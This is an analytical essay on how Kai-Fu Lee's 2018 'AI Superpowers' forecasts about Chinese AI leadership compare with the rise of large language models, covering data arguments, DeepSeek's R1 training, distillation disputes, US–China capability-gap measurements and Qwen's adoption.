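# How Kai-Fu Lee's AI Superpowers predictions held up in the large language model era

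## What Lee predicted in 2018 and the condition he attached

*AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* is a 2018 book by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee about competition between China and the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). Lee argued that AI had passed from an age of discovery, when progress depended on a few outstanding researchers, into an age of implementation, when the main work was applying known methods. He thought this change favoured China. Readers have disagreed about this implementation thesis, especially since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Chinese laboratories then closed much of the gap with American ones.

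Lee comes from Taiwan, earned a doctorate in speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on AI at Apple and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. He then founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018), he said the firm invests almost entirely in China and more in AI than in any other field. In 2023 he started a Chinese AI company, 01.AI. Both ventures gave him a financial stake in the outcome he forecast.

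### The technology

Lee's argument rests on deep learning. A neural network is a program that passes data through layers of simple calculations, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train the network by showing it many examples and adjusting the parameters so that its answers move closer to the right ones. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, so engineers don't have to decide in advance which features of the data matter. Lee's favourite illustration was a lending app. Engineers feed the network all the data they can get from an applicant's phone and set a goal, such as a low default rate. The network can then pick up even the slight correlation between the phone's battery level and repayment.

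In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) described the method's limits. It needed huge sets of labelled data and a great deal of compute, which is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Each system also worked in only one narrow domain. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, could not play chess.

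A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building one, the model learns from a vast body of text. People don't have to label the text, because the model learns by predicting the next word, which the text already contains. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Lee's 2018 argument was about a different kind of system, which learns from user data. These data are records of what people do in apps and services, such as clicks, purchases and payments.

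### From one breakthrough to a Chinese advantage

Lee considered deep learning, which he dated to about 2008, the only true breakthrough in more than sixty years of AI research. Earlier neural networks had lacked data and could find only fairly simple patterns. The internet supplied the data, and deep learning made it possible to find more complex patterns. He compared deep learning to electricity, which changed the world through the uses people found for it and did not need a second breakthrough to do so.

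If researchers publish their methods and those methods change slowly, a country gains less from having the best scientists and more from having enough good engineers. Lee and Matt Sheehan made this case most fully in *China's Rise in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. They listed four ingredients of success in an age of implementation: research talent, data, a company ecosystem and government policy.

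Lee thought the United States had a large lead in top AI talent. By his and Sheehan's subjective count, virtually all of the ten best AI researchers worked in the US or Canada. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he put the world's "super experts" at perhaps a thousand, with ten Americans for every Chinese researcher. He thought China had the larger share of the next hundred thousand, and a much larger share of a million less specialised engineers. He said China could therefore build AI products in quantity but was not equipped to disrupt the field. Some of his evidence came from a study by his own firm, Sinovation, which found that authors with Chinese names accounted for 23.2 percent of papers in the hundred leading AI journals and conferences in 2006 and 42.8 percent in 2015. The count includes Chinese researchers abroad, but Lee and Sheehan checked the authors' institutions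 and found that most worked in China.

Lee expected the American research lead to last but to matter less. In the McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he said that other countries would need at least 30 or 40 years to match the pull of American graduate schools, provided that the universities kept their funding and the graduates got visas.

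The case for Chinese entrepreneurs drew on the distinction between inventing a product ("0 to 1") and improving and spreading it ("1 to n"). Silicon Valley prizes originality and looks down on imitators. The Hoover Institution essay describes dozens or hundreds of Chinese start-ups rushing into any business that works, copying one another and fighting until a few remain. The process is wasteful, as Lee and Sheehan conceded, but it quickly tests many uses of a new technology. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee pointed out that Lee's stories of this "gladiatorial" contest include fraud and dirty tricks, which he thought produce dishonest companies more reliably than strong ones. He also asked why firms trained this way had done so little business outside China.

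Lee thought outsiders misread the Chinese government's role. He considered subsidies less important than the signal Beijing sent local officials with its 2017 AI plan, which was that promoting AI would help their careers and a failed project would do them little harm. Officials could then adapt roads for self-driving cars or buy AI systems for hospitals and schools. Lee told his New York audience that the plan brought no central funding he knew of, yet banks became more willing to buy AI software after reading it, and his portfolio companies sold more. He also expected China to launch first and fix problems later, while Western countries would argue about privacy, bias and lost jobs before launching.

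Lee and Sheehan named semiconductors as a further ingredient but left chip supply out of their comparison of the two countries because the technology was complex and its future uncertain.

### The tenfold data estimate

Lee and Sheehan gave data the most weight. They wrote that a competent team with plenty of data will generally outperform the world's best scientists with less. To support this, they cited a 2001 paper by Michele Banko and Eric Brill on resolving ambiguous words, which used a very large body of text rather than data on purchases or payments.

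At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee estimated that Chinese services had three to four times as many users as American ones and recorded three to four times as much data about each user, because people in China paid, travelled, ordered food and even filed taxes by phone. Together, these estimates imply nine to sixteen times as much data, which Lee rounded to ten. He argued that a Chinese company with the same skills and funding as an American rival would collect ten times the data and "therefore build better AI". In BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, Lee described a self-reinforcing loop in which more data makes a better product and newcomers find it ever harder to catch up. He expected the same loop to carry China and the United States far ahead of every other country.

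The estimate looks weaker beside Lee's own writing. In the Hoover Institution essay, he and Sheehan split data into breadth (how many users), depth (how much about each) and quality (how well structured and labelled). They called breadth roughly even, since the largest American companies draw users worldwide. They said China led only in depth, while the United States led in quality because its firms and public bodies already kept records in a form that software could use. On that account, the estimate should not include a multiplier for users. That leaves China with a three- or fourfold advantage in depth, which its poorer data quality would reduce further.

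Critics discounted China's data advantage further. McAfee accepted that phone payments were at least a hundred times more extensive in China than in the US, but noted that Visa alone handled transactions on a scale similar to WeChat Pay, one of the two dominant Chinese services, and that those two services kept their records to themselves. Data also loses value at different speeds: a tagged photograph of a bridge stays useful for fifty years, while a search for a pickup truck is worthless a year later. A bigger flow of data is therefore decisive in web search but matters much less in classifying photographs. And if the Chinese market was as peculiar as Lee said, data from it would be of little use elsewhere. Chen (2019) also warned that poor quality might limit the value of Chinese data, in *Now I Know my ABCs*, a paper for the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, and quoted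 the American investor Jim Breyer's view that US companies had better data.

### Four waves and several deadlines

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee divided AI applications into four waves and roughly estimated how capability was split between China and the United States in each. He did not predict that China would lead in all four.

| Wave | What it covers | 2018 | Five years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommendations, targeted advertising | Even | 60–40 for China |
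| Business AI | Loan decisions, fraud detection, medical records | 90–10 for the US | US still ahead |
| Perception AI | Face and speech recognition, sensors | 60–40 for China | 80–20 for China |
| Autonomous AI | Self-driving vehicles, robots, drones | 90–10 for the US | Even |

Lee thus expected China to lead in two of the four waves by about 2023. In the interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, he expected Americans to resist cameras and sensors on privacy grounds and Chinese citizens to accept them in return for convenience and security. He expected the US to lead in business AI "probably for five years or longer", because most Chinese companies had not yet digitised and organised their records. In autonomous AI, he thought the US had better technology but China would deploy it faster, which would yield more driving data and so better software. The investment firm Bowery Capital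 reported the same shift from 90–10 to an even split.

Lee's predictions are an experienced investor's hunches. In the McKinsey interview, he gives the United States a clear lead in internet AI, but in the book he rates it even with China. McAfee was amused by the irony that Lee, who insists so much on data, made a series of forecasts without any to support them.

Accounts of Lee's predictions also differ on when China would take the overall lead. In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, a review for *Fortune*, Clay Chandler (2018) wrote that China would overtake the United States "within a decade". Chen cited the same book for a figure of about five years. The NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, a notice of a talk Lee gave there, gives the shortest timeline, with China passing the US in business AI in as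 few as two years. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's prediction that the US would keep its lead in business AI for five years or more, unless the notice means commercial AI in general. Anyone judging Lee's timing has to choose among these forecasts, and the five-year splits in the table are the most specific.

Published estimates of the share of jobs AI would displace within ten or twelve years ran from 9 to about 46 percent, and Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that he leaned towards the higher estimates. He also said he was "pretty confident" that machines would not reach human intelligence within twenty years.

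### The condition

Lee's argument depends on AI research producing no new breakthrough. On October 5, 2018, when his host at the Council asked him about the age of implementation, he said his premise was that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, and that this premise "may very well be wrong". Another disruptive technology might make some kind of learning dramatically better, he said, and if it did, the United States would probably lead.

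He thought this possible within ten years but would not say how likely. He set it aside because there had been only one breakthrough in sixty-two years. That record is weaker support than it sounds. At a constant rate, it implies roughly a 15 percent chance of another breakthrough in any given decade, and the true rate is hard to estimate from a single event. Far more people and money were also going into AI in 2018 than in most of those years. Lee himself noted that many academics who preferred refining deep learning had left for companies, so those who stayed were more committed than ever to finding its successor.

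The condition also appears in the Hoover Institution essay, so it was not a slip in a live conversation. Lee and Sheehan describe the triggering event there as an advance as large as deep learning, a new method that makes algorithms far better at understanding and learning. They don't say how to recognise such an advance, which matters because large language models are a product of deep learning and can plausibly be called either a new approach or a very large application of the old one.

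Press accounts mostly dropped the condition, and many readers will have seen the forecast without it. Chandler's review does not mention it, and neither does *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race to Implement* (Barrett, 2018), which reports Lee's remark that the race was now about who could implement better, "not who can invent better". Lee's own essay for *Fortune* reduces the condition to "for now, at least".

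Lee and Sheehan expected any return to an age of discovery to be temporary. How long the Americans kept their advantage would depend on who made the discovery. Academics would publish it, and engineers everywhere could then apply it. A company such as Google might keep the method secret for longer. In the essay's most extreme case, a firm that kept a successor to deep learning permanently secret would gain "an incalculable advantage over all others".

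## Why critics say ChatGPT refuted the predictions

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, shortly before Lee's five-year forecasts came due. Many readers concluded that his predictions had failed, because none of his four waves of AI included language models and the company that made them famous was American.

Stephen Roach, a Yale economist and former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, made the case early, in a May 2023 column for Project Syndicate, also published as *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*. Lee had lectured to Roach's class in late 2019 and enthralled the students with the implementation thesis. Roach complained that Lee had left out language models. Lee had focused mostly on machines that take over particular human tasks and gave little thought to software with something like general intelligence. According to McAfee, Lee wrote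 in the book that general intelligence was possibly centuries away.

When The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, profiled Lee, critics had almost two more years of evidence. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, told the magazine that the prediction of Chinese leadership "certainly seems to have been premature" and that the US was dominating both research and products. In 2017, Chinese start-ups raised nearly half of the world's AI funding. By the time of the profile, China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and, according to data from the research firm Glass.AI, about as large as the United Kingdom's. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, repeated a story he called apocryphal, in which a senior Chinese official phones Lee to ask why the Americans came up with ChatGPT if China was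 going to be the AI superpower.

The profile appeared shortly before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with its R1 model. It calls the Biden administration "outgoing" and quotes a forecast for 2025 that Lee had made that same week, which places it in January 2025, before Biden left office on the 20th. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives January 20 as R1's release date. Sundararajan was therefore judging China's record before R1 came out, and by using the word "premature" he allowed for a later Chinese lead. The Glass.AI comparison measures the size of an industry, which is weak evidence about the quality of its best models.

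### User data and public text

The critics have a stronger case on data, which Lee ranked above every other ingredient. In a line that The Wire China quotes from the book, he called data the new oil and China "the new Saudi Arabia".

Lee's lending app has to learn from past loans labelled with their outcomes, and only lenders have those. Pre-training a language model doesn't require such records. Most of the text it uses comes from public web pages, books and computer code, so a developer can start without any customers. OpenAI had no payment app or delivery service, and hardly any consumer business before ChatGPT.

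English is also much more common than Chinese on the public web. Roughly two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use for pre-training, are in English, and about one in twenty is in Chinese. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside crawlers can't reach it. But Chinese laboratories can download the same archive, and a model can use much of what it learns in one language when it answers in another. China thus lost the advantage Lee had counted on, but the US did not gain one as exclusive.

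Matt Sheehan, Lee's co-author on the Hoover Institution essay, anticipated part of this. In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), he extended their comparison of the two countries' data to five dimensions, and the South China Morning Post reported his tally in *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

| Dimension | What it covers | Ahead in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users | Tied |
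| Depth | How much of each user's behaviour companies record | China |
| Quality | Accuracy, structure and storage | US |
| Diversity | Range of languages, ethnicities and nationalities | US |
| Access | Data from public spaces, largely cameras | China |

Sheehan, who called his assessment relatively subjective, scored data quantity as a tie because Chinese companies had huge home markets but few users abroad. WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook had 2.3 billion. He put China ahead in two other categories because of its data from bike rentals, meal orders and street cameras. Such data adds little to pre-training a language model, which depends much more on well-written text about many subjects.

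Lee ended by warning that new methods might sharply reduce the need for user data, which would make advanced chips and research talent more important. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models still need enormous amounts of human writing, but chips and research talent did become more important, as he had warned.

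In his review, McAfee similarly thought that data would rarely be the limiting factor in understanding people's interests or solving customer service problems. He counted a dozen companies that already had enough data to profile most Americans in depth. If that many companies have enough, having ten times as much is worth much less than Lee supposed.

Lee's defenders can answer that pre-training is only the start of making a product. An AI assistant that recommends films or restaurants needs up-to-date records, much as McAfee said of web search. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still lists data among China's strengths, along with energy and talent. Lee has moved towards this position too. In January 2025 he predicted a year of AI apps in which China would "shine again". His reason, that the Chinese teams behind TikTok and Temu know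 how to find out what users want, is more about product design than data.

It is also hard to separate the value of a company's data from the value of its customers. Bernard Leong, an AI entrepreneur in Singapore, told The Wire China that Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have an inherent advantage in distribution. They would have that advantage even if their data were useless for training models. The defence may be right about apps, but it can't justify Lee's claim that a Chinese company with ten times the data would build better AI, because the companies that built the best general models didn't have that data.

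### Discovery or implementation

Lee's implementation thesis assumed there would be no new breakthrough as large as deep learning. If language models are such a breakthrough, his forecast did not apply and ChatGPT does not count against it. If they are a known design built at a larger scale, ChatGPT does count against it, because Americans won the contest he expected China to win.

The design is the transformer, which Google researchers described in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. In training, a transformer processes a whole passage at once and calculates how relevant each word is to the others. Engineers can split that work across many chips, which lets them train much larger networks.

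"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, was public more than a year before Lee's book came out. OpenAI then trained ever larger transformers on ever more text, and up to GPT-3 in 2020 it published much of what it did. Transformers are a form of deep learning, the method Lee built his forecast on. Lee had argued that once a method is public, the advantage passes to whoever has plenty of competent engineers and data, but a San Francisco start-up took the lead. This is the worse reading for Lee because the outcome contradicts his own argument about public methods.

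Critics point out that Lee saw two limits in the deep learning of 2018. It needed labelled data, and it worked in only one domain at a time. GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text and could translate, summarise or answer questions after seeing a few examples. This is close to how Lee and Sheehan had described a successor to deep learning. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, so researchers only learned what very large transformers could do by building them.

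A second American advance supports the critics' case. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it kept most of the method secret. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on its index of capabilities, while models without reasoning gained 6. Some Chinese scientists also think the inventing still happens outside China. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University told the state-owned China Daily that China needed more breakthroughs of its own and fewer improvements on existing approaches (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

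The record partly supports both readings. The architecture was already known, and the discovery was that enlarging it kept improving results. Using that discovery required compute and public text, and China had no advantage in either, so the thesis was wrong mainly about which inputs AI would need. Exempting breakthroughs is a poor defence in any case. Without a test for recognising one, a sympathetic reader can classify every American success as discovery and every Chinese success as implementation, so that no result could count against Lee.

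### The censorship objection

Roach also concluded that censorship would leave China with "small language models". Language models learn from text, and Chinese censors remove whole subjects from what people in China can read, including the Cultural Revolution and the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. He inferred that Chinese models would learn from narrower and more distorted text. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content in 2022, against an average of 20. In April 2023 the Chinese internet regulator proposed requiring AI output to "embody core socialist values".

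His early evidence was weak. He cited reviewers' disappointment with Baidu's Ernie Bot, but it was among the first Chinese chatbots. He also cited a finding by the ratings company NewsGuard that ChatGPT produced more falsehoods in Chinese than in English. That finding may reflect the Chinese text available for training, but it concerned an American model.

Later models are a fairer test of the objection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 90.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, third in the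 world in July 2026.

Roach's argument therefore failed as a forecast about capability. Chinese developers can train on foreign text and restrict the answers afterwards, and forbidden political subjects make up a tiny part of what a model needs for mathematics or programming. Tests in science and code don't address his separate worry about what Chinese chatbots tell their users, because they contain no questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Chinese companies also need government permission before they launch a model, which can delay them.

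### Measuring the capability gap

Estimates of the gap in 2026 run from a few weeks to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from three different methods.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, and it measures how far Chinese models trail US models in months.

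CAISI runs the models itself. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) uses a technique from school examinations to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, so it succeeds half the time when the two are equal. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, and looks for the American model that had reached the same level earlier.

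Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning such a vote.

| | 2023–24 | Early 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models 4 to 14 months behind (range for 2023–25) | R1 at 139, OpenAI's o1 at 143 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 145, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (December 2025) |
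| CAISI | No contemporary evaluation | No contemporary evaluation | About 6 months (July 2026) |
| Stanford HAI | More than 300 Arena points (May 2023) | R1 briefly level with the top US model (February) | 39 Arena points (March 2026) |

From 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months and never held the lead. CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models only in September 2025. Fortune (2026) reported Stanford figures showing that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had over 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had under 1,000. With that gap, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 85 percent of the time. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026), which implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer 56 percent of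 the time.

Stanford's widely repeated figure of 2.7 percent comes from dividing those 39 points by the rating. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added a thousand points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent without any model improving.

CAISI found a much larger gap at almost the same time. In April 2026 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so the American model had about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. Votes on Arena depend partly on style, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate strong models. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. The two models scored within four points of each other on three mathematics competitions, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

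The same choice explains a dispute between CAISI and DeepSeek. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and published questions can leak into its training data, so unpublished tests deserve more weight. CAISI isn't neutral, since its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. The six-month figure in the table comes from the same method, which put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

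Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the lag depends on how fast models are improving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now". In December 2025, Qwen3-Max trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 9 points, or more than seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, a rough stand-in for Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models by four months and 8 points. The gap in points had barely changed, and faster progress among the best models probably explains much of the shorter lag in months.

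Kimi K3 set off the sharpest argument. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought it had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead. Moonshot's own results were more modest: K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind, and at least four months.

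British and American government testers measured only K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. ABC News reported that by September K3 had dropped from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

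American laboratories still lead in late 2026, but the size of the lead is disputed. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Such gaps can shrink simply because the leading models are already close to perfect scores. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily in October that China was two to three months behind. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

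## Why others say Chinese labs bore the predictions out

Lee's defenders, most prominently Lee himself, think the same lag of a few months supports his forecast. Americans made the discoveries, as he had expected, and Chinese labs soon offered models that were almost as good, charged much less for them, and let anyone download them.

### What DeepSeek saved

The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than four weeks later.

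According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the later model, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Many layers of the network contain a large number of small sub-networks called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model hold as much knowledge as a very large network while doing only as much calculation as a much smaller one.

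The design was several years old. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, traces it to Google's translation software in 2020 and to the Mixtral model of January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek added its own efficiency improvements. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token while it writes, which fills up a chip's memory. DeepSeek found a way to compress these results. It also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, so the model learned more from each passage.

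DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. With 2,048 of them, DeepSeek could finish the training in about 57 days.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, compared this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken about 11 times as many GPU-hours. Most of that difference comes from how many parameters each model uses. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text. So DeepSeek probably spent less than Meta mainly because it applied a published design that Meta had not used, which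 is what Lee thought Chinese engineers would be good at.

The $5.576 million figure leaves out earlier research, trial runs and the purchase of the hardware. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned against treating it as the cost of a frontier model. The figure is closer to what another company would pay to repeat the final training run if it already had DeepSeek's recipe. It isn't comparable to an American laboratory's whole budget, which covers years of research.

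### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek began with the base version of V3, which had been through pre-training only, and used it to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. Engineers gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for setting out the answer in the right format. The training program then compared each attempt's reward r with those of the other attempts:

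A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, without ever showing the model a worked solution.

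On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. But its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, about 800,000 further training samples and more rounds of reward-based training. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, but it was far better at following instructions and at general conversation.

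The scoring rule makes training more efficient. The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good each attempt is, while DeepSeek compared the attempts with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the usual method can do about as well after careful tuning but uses more compute. The new result was that a model could learn long chains of reasoning without any human-written examples of them, though OpenAI may already have known this.

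### Was R1 research?

R1 is awkward for Lee's defenders because he said in 2018 that China was not equipped to disrupt the field, and R1 looks more like research than the application of a known method.

Lee's answer is that DeepSeek reverse-engineered the way to train reasoning models and then released it. He said this at a technology forum in Beijing in March 2025, according to Liang and Li in *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*. On this account, OpenAI made the discovery and DeepSeek worked out how to copy it. Lee and Sheehan had feared that an American company might keep its lead by hiding a discovery, but the timing supports Lee, since OpenAI's secrecy about reasoning models gained it only about four months.

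But Lee's thesis was about engineers applying published methods, and in this case there was no published method to apply. DeepSeek's researchers had to find one that worked, and then published it for everyone, including Americans. Lee was right that China would follow quickly, but he underrated Chinese researchers, who did part of the work he had expected Americans to do.

### The distillation dispute

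Some American companies think Chinese laboratories have followed them less honestly than this account suggests, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If Chinese laboratories keep up by copying American answers, they have shown less engineering skill than Lee's defenders suppose.

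DeepSeek partly addresses the charge in its paper. It says it trained V3's base version on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed knowledge from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not include such text on purpose. This denial is about pre-training, and the accusation is broader.

R1-Zero is harder to explain as a copy. Its rewards depended on whether it got the right answer, and OpenAI hid its reasoning models' full working from users, so DeepSeek had no complete examples to imitate. Still, this kind of training can only strengthen good attempts that the base model already sometimes makes. According to DeepSeek's paper, V3 could make them because its training data included a large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. If OpenAI's models wrote some of that material, they contributed to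 R1's initial ability, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Even if the accusations of copying are entirely true, they do little to weaken the claim that China implements quickly, since Lee never denied that Chinese start-ups copy. The accusations do more to weaken his expectation that China would pull ahead, because a lab that learns from a rival's model has to wait for the rival's next one, and the rival can close the lab's accounts.

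### How Qwen overtook Llama

R1 made Chinese open-weight models famous, but developers download Alibaba's Qwen models far more often. Meta's Llama was an early default for people who wanted to run a model themselves, and it still had the most downloads at the start of 2025. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and finds that Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025.

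Hugging Face published a broader count in August 2026. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, reports the download figures from that count, and *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) gives the number of derived models, which other developers made by adapting existing ones.

| Count | Qwen | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads to September 2025 (*The ATOM Report*) | 325.4 million | 323.7 million (Llama) |
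| All downloads to March 2026 (*The ATOM Report*) | 942.1 million | 476.0 million (Llama) |
| Downloads in 2026, to August (Hugging Face) | 2,045 million | 227 million |
| Derived models, August 2026 (Hugging Face) | 151,448 | About 58,000 |

The two sets of download figures can't be combined into one series, because *The ATOM Report* leaves out many smaller and adapted models. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads across all platforms. Fortune (2026) described that as the total for six months, while eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) called it cumulative, which is more consistent with Hugging Face's count.

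Downloads are a rough guide to use. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts can add thousands to the count, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people adds one. Research papers provide another measure. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at papers that relied on a single family of models and found Qwen in 22.0 percent of them. Qwen accounted for 49.9 percent of the papers that used an open-weight family, and Chinese models together accounted for 60.5 percent. The two Qwen figures imply that only about 44 percent of all the papers used an open-weight model, so most used a closed one, and the leading closed models are American.

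Qwen succeeded partly because it had little American competition in open models. Alibaba has released more than 460 models, while Meta released few in the year before *The ATOM Report* appeared, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which draws on the same data as *The ATOM Report*, found Chinese models ahead on every measure of adoption but suggested the US might have the smartest open models again in 2026.

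Qwen is good evidence that Chinese companies can spread a technology well beyond China, which McAfee had doubted. But it differs somewhat from Lee's prediction that Chinese companies would win by gathering data from users at home. He did not foresee them giving their models away to developers abroad, as Alibaba does with Qwen, even though it earns nothing directly from free downloads.

### Lee's own company

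Lee tested the thesis himself by launching 01.AI in July 2023, calling language models "a historic opportunity that China cannot miss", as TIME reported. The company was valued at $1 billion within eight months, thanks to an open model that beat American rivals on several measures, according to *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024). Alibaba invested and supplied some of the chips. In May 2024 the company launched Wanzhi, a free office assistant, and a larger model for businesses, priced well below OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

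Lee's 2018 argument implies that 01.AI should have done well, since it had capable engineers, a known method, a famous founder and a huge home market. But in January 2025 Lee announced that it would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones. Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese business site, says 01.AI handed most of its model-training team to Alibaba around then.

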